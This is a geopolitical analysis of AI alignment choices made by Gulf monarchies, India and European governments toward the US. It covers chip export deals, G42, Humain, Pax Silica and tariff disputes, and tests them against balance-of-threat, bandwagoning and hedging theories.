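G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 also moved work onto Microsoft's cloud and that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. Laïdi and Tiberghien describe the break with China as a condition of the deal. The deal is a much clearer case of American leverage than the June 2026 order on Fable 5, because the Emiratis knew what they had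 to do to get the technology.

When Tahnoon dined with Trump in Washington in March 2025, getting more chips was among his top priorities. Adamson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urged caution because of Abu Dhabi's extensive ties to Beijing. Two months later, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States, with G42 leading the consortium. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

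The agreement allowed the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. G42's share alone provided far more computing power than the diffusion rule would have permitted, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. In return, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

The chips came slowly, and American companies got them first. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported in October that Washington had apparently left G42 out of an early round of exports. Microsoft said the next month that its Emirati data centres already held the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and that it had licences for another 60,400. Later in November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that Washington had cleared G42 and Saudi Arabia's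 Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. G42's allowance was 7 percent of the yearly ceiling in the May agreement.

Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called these vague and urged the department to publish them. A buyer that is unsure what is required has an incentive to offer more than the minimum, and G42 did. It built a "Regulated Technology Environment", which was already running when American and Emirati officials met on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It also agreed to a monitoring system that would let American policymakers check who was using its clusters. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for Pax Silica, told Congress that the system was "unprecedented"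 and might spread to other members of the group.

### Emirati investments and models

Abu Dhabi also owns part of the industry it depends on. MGX, a state-backed investment company that Tahnoon chairs, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and it was one of the four initial equity investors in Stargate in the United States.

If American AI companies capture much of the world's future income, these stakes will give Abu Dhabi some of it, which is useful because it expects to sell less oil. But the shares would not rise in value if Washington cut the Emirates off, so they don't insure it against losing access. MGX helped lead Anthropic's funding round in February 2026, but four months later Emiratis lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

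Some Emirati money went to businesses close to the president. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to TNW, a company linked to Tahnoon also bought 49 percent of World Liberty shortly before Trump returned to office. Democrats in Congress raised the purchase at a hearing on the chip exports. Helberg rejected the implication and said Washington wanted to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct. If the payments influenced the terms, neither Walt's theory nor Schweller's would explain those terms, because both theories are about the interests of states.

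The Emirates also build their own models. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi released the first Falcon models in 2023. In September 2025 a state-funded university and G42 released K2 Think, which they built on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. G42 had removed Huawei's hardware by then, but a leading Emirati model still started from Chinese weights. The university later trained a successor, K2-V2, from scratch.

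The models Abu Dhabi has built are the best evidence that it is hedging in AI, because it could have bought better ones. It could run its own models if it lost access to American ones, though it would still need American chips.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund backs the company, which builds data centres and Arabic-language AI. In August 2025 Humain released a chat app and said it would open data centres with American chips in early 2026, according to AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf. Humain invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in early 2026.

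By September 2026 Humain planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and said construction was on schedule despite the war with Iran. The Saudi newspaper *Al Eqtisadiah* (2026) reported that Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that sum would pay for about 80 megawatts, so most of the plan still needs funding.

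Chinese companies play a larger role in Saudi computing than in G42's. Alibaba has run a cloud joint venture in the kingdom since 2022, Huawei opened a group of data centres in Riyadh in 2023, and the state oil company Aramco began using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025. Humain, which needs American licences, promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Riyadh has kept Chinese suppliers away from the company that buys American chips while letting them serve other customers. Washington still approved as many chips for Humain as for G42.

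Saudi Arabia has asked for more protection than the UAE has. Laïdi and Tiberghien list three Saudi conditions for establishing relations with Israel: an American security guarantee approved by Congress, access to civilian nuclear technology, and a credible process for resolving the Palestinian conflict. In November 2025, in the same week as the chip approval, Trump agreed to sell Saudi Arabia F-35 fighter jets, although it had not recognised Israel. As a precaution, Saudi Arabia had also been repairing its relations with Iran since 2023, with China's help, but Iran still attacked it in 2026.

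### Qatar and Oman

Qatar has the strongest written American security promise of the three, but recent experience has also given it the most reason to doubt such promises. It hosts the largest American base in the region, offered Trump a $400 million jet and pledged more than a trillion dollars in investment. In September 2025 Israel, another American partner, bombed a building in Doha where Hamas representatives were meeting. Laïdi and Tiberghien conclude that the attack exposed "the fragility – if not the absence – of its security guarantee". Three weeks later Trump issued an executive order promising to defend Qatar, but they still expected Doha to hedge partially against Washington.

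In AI, Qatar has mostly moved closer to the United States. Its sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. In December Qatar created a national AI company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. The partnership somewhat diversifies Qatar's funding, but the country's data centres will probably still run on American chips.

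Qatar signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 January 2026 and the Emirates followed within days, about a month after the group's launch. Saudi Arabia did not join with them. Both signatures came before the war with Iran, so the war can't explain them. Qatar's signature is consistent with fear, because it came four months after the attack on Doha, but signing a declaration commits a state to too little to be strong evidence of either motive.

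Oman has tried to stay on good terms with both Washington and Tehran. In 2025 it hosted and mediated nuclear talks between them. Israel attacked Iran two days before the next round was due in Muscat, and American bombers joined the campaign nine days later. Oman was mediating again when the war began in February 2026. Washington used Oman as a go-between but didn't let its mediation delay an attack. Trump did not visit Oman on the May 2025 tour that produced the AI agreements. Neutrality may partly explain this, but Oman is also much poorer than its neighbours and has less to invest in American companies.

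### The war with Iran

After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Tehran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March 2026 these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

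Reuters' sources said the Emirates would probably replace the single campus with a network of data centres across the country, though the first phase would go ahead at the current site. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The new designs include electronic jamming and interceptors against drones and missiles. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

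The attacks weaken the argument that hosting American data centres makes a country safer. Before the war, Laïdi and Tiberghien observed that Iran's threats had grown as the Gulf states aligned more closely with the United States. They also listed attacks that drew no American response, including the 2019 strike that shut down half of Saudi oil production and a 2022 drone attack on Abu Dhabi. In 2026 the United States did fight, but it still could not protect every building.

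Even so, the Emirates moved closer to Washington. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* cites American officials who said the Emirates took part in military strikes, intercepted Iranian missiles and drones, and helped protect shipping. Tahnoon also approached the White House directly after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. Abu Dhabi had a practical reason to stay close, because its data centres now needed air defences as well as chips, and the United States was a main supplier of both.

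### The July 2026 export rule

On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category with the most favourable treatment. The UAE was the first Arab state in the group, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The department's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributes the upgrade to the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

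Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, warns that press reports exaggerated the change, because the exemptions apply only to recipients the department has approved by name. The arrangement is still unusual, as the text of the rule shows (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Washington generally does not enforce its licence requirement for AI chips going to other countries in the group, but for the Emirates it kept the requirement and then exempted government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies. Emirati state-owned corporations don't qualify automatically. MGX is not on the list either, but the department promised to review applications involving it favourably.

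The exemptions for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the companies must become American by then or apply for approval again. TNW cites a Bloomberg report that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls. One answer is Emirati help in the war, but the Emirates had already given that help by July, so Washington was rewarding past conduct. The April deadline gives Washington something to bargain with in future.

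| Project | Announced | Chip permission | Built by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus (G42) | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | Two buildings for the first 200 MW |
| Humain's Saudi data centres | More than 6 GW | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in November 2025 | On schedule, according to Humain |

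G42's two finished buildings will supply 4 percent of the UAE-US AI campus's planned capacity, 19 months after the announcement. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they are entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the same developer is about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

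Aleria, like G42, is an Emirati chip buyer. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes an expansion that also includes a data centre in the United States. Aleria was not on the July list, so any of those chips bound for the Emirates would have needed separate approval.

### Gain or protection

Abu Dhabi's behaviour before the war fits Schweller's theory better than Walt's. It asked mainly for chips, data centres and shares, as a government seeking profit would. It also let a purchase of F-35s lapse. Washington had promised the jets when Abu Dhabi established relations with Israel in 2020, but the sale stalled over American concerns about Emirati military ties to China. According to Middle East Eye, the Emirates said in 2024 that they were no longer interested, partly because of the restrictions attached. A government mainly concerned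 with protection from Iran would probably have accepted those restrictions.

Differences in ambition explain the three monarchies' AI concessions to Washington better than differences in danger. All three fear Iran, host American forces and lie within range of Iranian missiles, so if fear were driving their AI policies, they should have made similar concessions at about the same time. But Abu Dhabi's G42 removed its Chinese equipment more than a year before Saudi Arabia's Humain existed, and later agreed to let Washington monitor its clusters. Abu Dhabi wants to be a global centre for AI as oil becomes less important, and it started earlier.

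Schweller's theory is less able to explain what happened when the rewards were delayed. It predicts that states that join for gain will leave when the gains stop. From May to November 2025 G42 had no licence under the new agreement, yet it offered more security measures and kept waiting, probably because it had no alternative. Just Security noted in 2025 that Huawei's first announced deployment of AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips. Abu Dhabi could hardly switch to a supplier with so little to sell, so its patience is poor evidence of loyalty or fear.

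Since February 2026, Walt's theory has explained more of the Emirates' behaviour. They balanced against Iran, which was attacking them, by fighting beside the United States. They also accepted an AI permission that expires in nine months, and G42 began to consider American ownership. These concessions fit the prediction that an ally with a more dangerous enemy will tolerate worse terms from its protector. But G42 had already agreed to American monitoring by February, so the war cannot explain all of the concessions.

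Abu Dhabi would probably have wanted the campus even if Iran had been friendly, but without the war Washington would have been much less likely to upgrade the Emirates' export status in July. The prospect of gain therefore explains what the Emirates wanted, and the common enemy helps explain why Washington gave them more of it.

### Which Chinese ties survived

G42 seems to have cut its ties to Chinese hardware. Helberg told Congress that, after thorough checks and to the best of his knowledge, the company had severed its links to China. The Emirates have been less willing to give up other relationships. They kept military ties to China even though this lost them the F-35s, and in 2024 they joined BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Their trade with Russia rose from $4 billion in 2021 to $10 billion in 2024.

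How much a Gulf state stood to lose by keeping ties with China therefore depended on what Washington could withhold. If G42 had kept Huawei, it would have lost access to Nvidia, for which it had no adequate substitute, and the Emirates gave way. They held out over the F-35s, for which they had an alternative in French combat aircraft, having ordered 80 Rafale jets in 2021.

Saudi Arabia seems to have given up less than the Emirates. By November 2025 Washington had approved its chip purchases and Trump had agreed to sell it F-35s, while Chinese cloud companies still operated in the kingdom. Saudi Arabia has not received the favourable export status that Washington gave the Emirates, but the Commerce Department justified that status by citing Emirati military help. No public evidence shows that Chinese technology is the reason Saudi Arabia lacks it. Saudi Arabia did give way on BRICS, according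 to Laïdi and Tiberghien, who say it complied with Trump's threats against countries that joined.

### Aligned from strength, or hedging?

Chatham House presents the Emirates as its model of alignment from a position of strength. It argues that Abu Dhabi gave up hope of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access and investment, and used its capital, energy and location to get good terms, becoming "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

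Laïdi and Tiberghien argue instead that the Gulf monarchies are hedging against three risks from the United States. American presidents might support political change in the region, as Obama cautiously did, or make a deal with Iran without consulting the Gulf states. The United States might also lose interest in the region as it needs less of its oil. China became Saudi Arabia's main oil customer, and Russia helped the Saudis control oil prices. Laïdi and Tiberghien think these ties strengthened the Gulf states' bargaining position with Washington. An analyst quoted by Middle East Eye calls the Emirates the "most serious" hedger in the Gulf.

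The argument is convincing for oil and diplomacy but less so for AI. Laïdi and Tiberghien say that the states they call hedgers do not depend on the United States for security, yet their chapter on the Gulf describes states that cannot defend themselves and need American guarantees. They also list the Microsoft deal among the limits of hedging, and say that the Gulf states have gone along with Washington's enormous financial demands. Russian trade and Chinese oil sales would not help a ministry that lost its AI supplier.

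Chatham House's reading fits the AI record better, but it overstates Emirati strength. If Abu Dhabi had bargained as well as the paper suggests, it should have secured lasting access to chips. After G42 removed Huawei, accepted American monitoring and pledged investment, it got permission to buy chips for nine months. The Emirates' money and electricity gave them priority over most other buyers, but Washington can still decide each year whether they keep it.

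### Verdicts

Bandwagoning for profit best explains Emirati AI policy up to the war, and probably Qatar's AI investments. The April 2027 deadline will test it. If Washington refuses to renew G42's access and Abu Dhabi does not look for other suppliers, even though good ones are available by then, protection must matter more to it than gain. Records showing that Emirati negotiators offered to give up chips for a defence treaty would also count against Schweller's explanation.

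Walt's balance-of-threat theory best explains the wartime alliance with Washington and much of Saudi Arabia's bargaining, in which promises of defence came before computing. None of the three governments is balancing against the United States. Walt's explanation would weaken if Iran made a lasting peace with its neighbours and they kept making the same concessions for American AI.

Hedging describes the Gulf states' foreign policy better than their AI policy. The Emirati models are a limited fallback, and Chinese cloud providers in Saudi Arabia give some organisations there another supplier, though perhaps its only advantage is price. Hedging would become the better explanation of their AI policies if any of the three states paid to ensure that hospitals, power stations and ministries could keep running on such systems without American help. An Emirati decision to keep G42 under local ownership,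 even if that meant getting fewer chips, would also be evidence of hedging.

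## India

India has a stronger reason than the Gulf monarchies to side with the United States against China, but weaker ties to Washington. Its army faces China's along a disputed border of more than 3,000 kilometres, where at least 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash in June 2020. India has no defence treaty with the United States and hosts no American bases, and Russia is still its largest arms supplier. The border dispute matters more under Walt's theory, while India's reliance on Russian arms matters more under hedging theory.

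### Many partners and no allies

Since independence in 1947, Indian governments have tried not to depend on any one great power. During the Cold War they called this non-alignment, which meant staying out of both blocs. Indian officials now speak of multi-alignment, which means working closely with several powers, including some that are hostile to each other. India belongs to the Quad, a group with the United States, Japan and Australia that is partly a response to China. It also belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia.

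Laïdi and Tiberghien call India's policy "asymptotic alignment", after the curve that approaches a line without touching it. India moved very close to the United States between 2020 and 2024 but refused to let the Quad become an alliance. Of the eight countries they class as hedgers, only India abstained on all 12 United Nations resolutions on Ukraine that they examined. They think the United States tolerated this until mid-2025 because it needs India to help contain China on land and in the Indian Ocean.

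India's most costly effort to stay independent has been in weapons. Russia supplied 72 percent of its arms imports in 2010–2014 but only 36 percent in 2020–2024, as India bought more from the United States, France and Israel. Changing suppliers means retraining crews and stocking different spare parts, so this is good evidence that India will bear real costs to avoid dependence. But the change took a decade, and Russian S-400 missiles still helped defend India during its brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025.

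### TRUST and the tariff dispute

In February 2025 Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched a technology initiative called TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. It replaced a Biden-era programme on chips, AI and defence technology. The two governments promised a plan by the end of the year for financing, building and powering large American AI facilities in India.

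Relations soon worsened. *India and the United States* (Raja Mohan, 2026) argues that Trump's involvement in the May conflict between India and Pakistan revived an old Indian suspicion that Washington favours Pakistan. On 27 August the American tariff on Indian goods rose to 50 percent. Half of it was a "reciprocal" tariff of the kind Trump imposed on most countries, and half was a penalty for buying Russian oil. A few days later Modi went to China for a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit.

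India and the United States announced a trade framework in early February 2026. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, reports that Trump said he would cut the reciprocal tariff to 18 percent and drop the oil penalty after Modi agreed to stop buying Russian crude. Under the framework, India would reduce its own tariffs on American industrial goods, and the two countries would trade more GPUs and other data-centre equipment.

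### The New Delhi summit and Pax Silica

Later that month India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first global AI summit in a developing country. The United States and China both supported its closing declaration, although the United States had refused to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary, which made it easier to sign.

India joined Pax Silica on 20 February, during the summit. It was not in the initial group in December, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but it was invited in January. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, signed the Pax Silica declaration and a bilateral addendum, the India–US AI Opportunity Partnership, with American officials, according to Gulf Today (2026). The addendum is mostly a statement of intentions and returns to the aims of TRUST.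 In it, the two countries pledged to align their regulatory systems and strengthen chip and energy supply chains, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*.

Hours after the ceremony, the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, and Trump announced a 10 percent levy on all countries instead, as The Wire reported. India had spent months bargaining its rate down to 18 percent, but countries that had conceded nothing would now pay only 10 percent.

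| Date | American tariffs on India | AI and technology |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | TRUST begins |
| August 2025 | Total reaches 50% | |
| February 2026 | Trump offers 18%; the court then strikes down the reciprocal tariffs | India joins Pax Silica |
| June 2026 | | India loses access to Fable 5, then signs the AI Opportunity Statement |
| July 2026 | New 10% duty, with 45% of exports exempt | |
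| November 2026 | Washington proposes up to 25%, or 17% with a trade deal | India signs the San Francisco Declaration |

The trade agreement was still unsigned on 3 November, when the White House listed it among the deals Trump had "secured", according to IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026). On 15 November India joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which treats sensitive technologies and the infrastructure behind them as a shared security concern. The declaration gives India no automatic access to controlled technology, as Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes.

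Washington had proposed the new tariff of up to 25 percent by 26 November. Dey (2026) reports in *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks* that India's rate was the second-highest among the 14 economies on the list, after Vietnam's, and that hearings will begin on 25 January. American officials accuse India of subsidising more manufacturing than its market can absorb, citing its capacity to make 154 gigawatts of solar modules against domestic demand for 53.

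Unlike the June order on Fable 5, this threat came with a clear demand that India sign a trade agreement, which would lower the rate to 17 percent. It also puts pressure on the kind of industrial subsidy India might use to build its own AI hardware. An Indian minister nevertheless called the proposed reduction a significant achievement, according to Hindustan Times' *'Excellent trade deal with US'* (2026).

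### India after the June access cut

The day after Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5, Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament who leads the youth wing of Modi's party, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability" (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to rely on open-source models.

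India's government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure to limit the damage from future restrictions, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development As US Bars*. French President Emmanuel Macron said that France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI (Kapoor, 2026, *National Security vs AI Access*).

India still attended a Pax Silica summit less than two weeks after the cut and signed the AI Opportunity Statement there. Krishnan said countries should avoid depending too much on "any one geography or any one source of supply" for technology (South Asian Herald, 2026). The remark was uncontroversial at a meeting about reducing dependence on China, but it applied equally to American models.

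### American investment and Indian computing

American companies' plans for India are far larger than the government's own AI programme.

| Investor | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam | $15 billion | Five years |
| Microsoft, for cloud and AI | $17.5 billion | 2026–2029 |
| Amazon, across all its Indian businesses | $35 billion | To 2030 |
| IndiaAI Mission (Indian government) | About $1.25 billion | Five years from 2024 |

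Google and Microsoft alone plan to spend 26 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. This comparison leaves out Amazon because its figure includes warehouses and deliveries. The government has encouraged foreign companies to build more. Its February 2026 budget offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres.

The IndiaAI Mission, approved by the cabinet in March 2024, subsidises computing for Indian researchers and start-ups. By early 2026 it had arranged access to about 38,000 GPUs at an average of 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar, and the IT minister said another 20,000 would follow. Indian companies own and run most of the machines, so an American cloud provider could not switch them off. But the chips come mainly from Nvidia, AMD and other American designers, and 38,000 is less than a tenth of the number the Emirates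 could import each year under their 2025 agreement.

The mission also supports Indian models. It lent Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sarvam had based an earlier model on one from France's Mistral, but at the New Delhi summit it presented two that it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has about $110 million from the mission and released a 17-billion-parameter model at the same event. Both developers concentrate on Indian languages. Their models could handle translation and public enquiries in an emergency, but they are much smaller than frontier models and could not replace them in cyber defence.

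### What India allows from China

India restricted Chinese technology years before it joined Pax Silica. In April 2020 it began requiring government approval for any investment from countries that share a land border with it. After the fatal clash that June, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and later hundreds more. In 2021 it limited telecom operators to equipment from "trusted" sources, which in practice kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks.

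India has been more relaxed about Chinese AI models. In January 2025 the IT minister said India would host the open-weight models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own servers, which would keep Indian users' data in the country. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices. India objects mainly to Chinese companies handling Indian data or running Indian networks, and using a downloaded model doesn't require either.

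Indian factories are harder to separate from China. Laïdi and Tiberghien put China's trade surplus with India at about $100 billion, and according to the American tariff complaint, Indian electronics makers import chips and other critical parts from China.

India appears to have stayed out of China's new AI organisation. It belongs to Pax Silica, and Radio Azattyk described Kazakhstan as the only Pax Silica member to join the Chinese organisation.

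### Whether the tariffs slowed alignment

Walt's theory predicts that India will align with Washington because China is the greater danger. The evidence for how India ranked its threats predates its AI decisions, as a fair test requires. After the 2020 clash, India moved tens of thousands of troops to the Chinese border and soon restricted Chinese companies.

The tariffs damaged the political relationship. India was due to host a Quad leaders' summit in 2025, but it did not take place that year. Modi's trip to China in August was his first in seven years. But relations with China had begun to improve in October 2024, when the two countries agreed on border patrols, so the tariffs cannot fully explain the improvement.

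Military and commercial cooperation with the United States continued. In October 2025, with the 50 percent tariff in force, the two countries signed a ten-year defence framework. Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced their investments between October and December. The tariffs delayed India's entry into Pax Silica by at most about two months, since the group was only formed in December.

Laïdi and Tiberghien listed India among the states that were resisting American coercion by turning to Russia and China. Their book appeared online on 24 February 2026, four days after India joined Pax Silica and a few weeks after Trump said India would stop buying Russian oil. They were right that the dispute revived Indian distrust of the United States, but they overestimated how far India would go in response.

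The tariffs are a weak test of Walt's claim that threatening behaviour drives partners away. They hurt Indian exporters, but they did not endanger Indian territory, as Chinese troops could. Closer American military support for Pakistan would be a stronger test, because Pakistan, like China, is an enemy on India's border.

### What India obtained by joining

India only partly fits Schweller's profile of an early joiner. It had a grievance over the diffusion rule's cap on its chip imports, and it has land and a huge market to offer. But its software services industry employs more than five million people, so it has much more to protect than the Gulf states do.

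Raja Mohan sees large gains for India. He argues that no other partner offers computing on the American scale, and that Trump is "effectively upgrading India" from the diffusion rule's middle tier. But Washington had dropped the tiers for every country nine months before India joined Pax Silica, so India no longer faced a cap when it joined. No public document guarantees it a supply of chips or models.

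The three companies announced their big investments before Washington invited India, so the investments were not a reward for joining. The companies wanted Indian customers, engineers and data centre sites whatever group India belonged to. India did gain from the removal of the oil penalty, but Roy links that to Russian crude, not to AI. The promised 18 percent rate lost its value on the day India signed.

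In return, India gave up little that it wanted to keep. It had already excluded Huawei from its networks for its own reasons, whereas Abu Dhabi's G42 had to remove Chinese equipment to get American chips. The promise to align regulation with Washington could become a burden, but the Indian government already preferred light rules on AI. Joining therefore required almost as little sacrifice as Schweller says it usually does, though India got very little for it.

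India has bargained harder over trade, where more was at stake. Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) reported on 13 November that India was waiting to see what tariffs its competitors would pay, and that the United States had promised it a better rate than theirs. A government acting mainly out of fear of China would have had reason to settle sooner.

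### What India has paid for insurance

The IndiaAI Mission is the obvious candidate for an AI hedge, but the cabinet approved it before Trump returned to office and more than two years before the June order. Its main purpose was to give Indian developers cheap computing. It costs about $250 million a year on average, a twentieth of the fund that some people proposed after the cut.

The government has given up more convenience in office software. During the tariff dispute, ministers promoted products from the Indian company Zoho as alternatives to American ones, and the government has moved about 1.2 million employees' email to Zoho's platform. Because the switch started with email rather than power grids or hospitals, it looks at least as much like support for a local company as like insurance.

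India's record in other technologies suggests that it can build a backup but may not maintain it. Its digital payments system works independently of the American card networks, although most Indians use it through apps owned by Google and Walmart. India also built NavIC, a regional alternative to GPS, but by July 2025 only four of its 11 satellites were providing full positioning services.

### A broker between rule-makers

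*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that India's many partnerships are a source of influence. Nobody can fully explain how advanced AI models reach their answers, so governments can't easily check each other's systems or agree on what makes one safe or fair. They fall back on audits, certificates and shared principles. This gives an opening to countries that several camps trust. Tran calls these countries technological swing states.

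In Tran's account, India practises "normative intermediation", which means proposing principles that rival camps can all accept. As host of the G20 in 2023, India promoted phrases such as "AI for All" and moved the discussion from security towards development. According to Tran, other governments then had to address development to keep their legitimacy, and similar language appeared in later negotiations. Tran describes different strategies for South Korea, which delays its commitments, and Singapore, which works with different partners on different issues.

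The New Delhi summit partly supports this account, since India got Washington and Beijing to endorse the same text. But a broker gains little if the parties agree only to a text that commits them to nothing. Tran's evidence is mostly about language and includes no case in which the United States or China changed a rule because of India. During the same summit, India promised to align its regulation with one of the two rivals. A country that wanted to stand between them would also have had good reason to join China's organisation, as Kazakhstan did. India's position between the camps also did not earn it an exemption from the June order.

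Tran says the theory does not depend on whether governments act deliberately, and calls the three cases an initial exploration. Without a claim about intentions, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the theory.

### Evasive balancing

In *Evasive balancing* (2020), the Indian political scientist Rajesh Rajagopalan argues that India is balancing against China while trying to reassure Beijing that it is not. This differs from hedging because India has already decided which country threatens it. Rajagopalan expected the policy to fail because China could see what India was doing and would not believe the reassurance, while India's partners might start to doubt its commitment. The border clash five months after his article supports his claim that China would not be reassured.

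His account fits India's technology policy well. The 2020 investment rule applies to all of India's land neighbours, and the telecom rule refers only to trusted sources, but both mainly affected Chinese companies. The San Francisco Declaration does not name China either, but this is weaker evidence because American drafters also often leave China out of such texts.

Rajagopalan wrote before India had much reason to fear losing access to American technology. His theory explains why India joins groups directed at China but avoids saying that they are. It doesn't explain why India would want a backup for American AI.

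### Verdicts on India

Walt's theory best explains the direction of India's AI policy. India excluded Chinese companies from sensitive networks when China became more dangerous, and it kept moving closer to the United States on technology through a year of tariffs. The concept of evasive balancing usefully refines the theory by explaining why India is cautious about saying that it is balancing against China. If India let Huawei into its 5G networks while Chinese troops were still massed on the border, that would be strong evidence against Walt's explanation.

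Bandwagoning for profit explains India's bargaining over trade and its tax breaks for foreign cloud companies, but not its entry into Pax Silica, which brought it no clear reward. A trade agreement that guaranteed India access to chips or frontier models would strengthen Schweller's case considerably.

India has hedged for decades in arms and diplomacy, but it has so far spent little on hedging in AI. The next national budget, due on 1 February 2027, should show whether that is changing. Funding for reserve computing in hospitals, power grids and defence would show that the government is serious about the strategy it began in June. If the extra money goes only to cheap GPUs for start-ups, India will still be pursuing industrial policy rather than hedging.

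## European governments

Europe is the best place to test whether fear of a third state draws allies towards the AI leader, because its governments face the same American lead in AI but different threats. Poland borders Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. France lies more than a thousand kilometres further west and has its own nuclear weapons. Denmark also fears Russia but has had to resist an American claim to its territory.

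Germany, France, Denmark and Poland make much of their technology policy through the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must both approve. Britain left the EU in 2020 and negotiates its own terms with Washington.

### What ties Europe to Washington

European armies rely on American forces for intelligence, missile warning and long-range transport. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and European governments saw how quickly they too could lose such help. They have raised their defence budgets, but replacing what the Americans provide will take years.

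The war in Ukraine affected even the EU's first AI summit, held in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that Ukraine was added to the programme after two American envoys flew in from talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow. Leaders who had come to discuss their dependence on American technology also had to decide who would represent Europe in the peace negotiations. They chose the EU institutions along with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

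Some governments need American protection more than others. Poland spent about 4.5 percent of its output on defence in 2025, the highest share in NATO, and buys much of its equipment from American companies. Germany hosts tens of thousands of American troops. Britain has nuclear weapons, but its submarines carry American-made missiles. France builds its own missiles and has depended less on Washington since de Gaulle's time.

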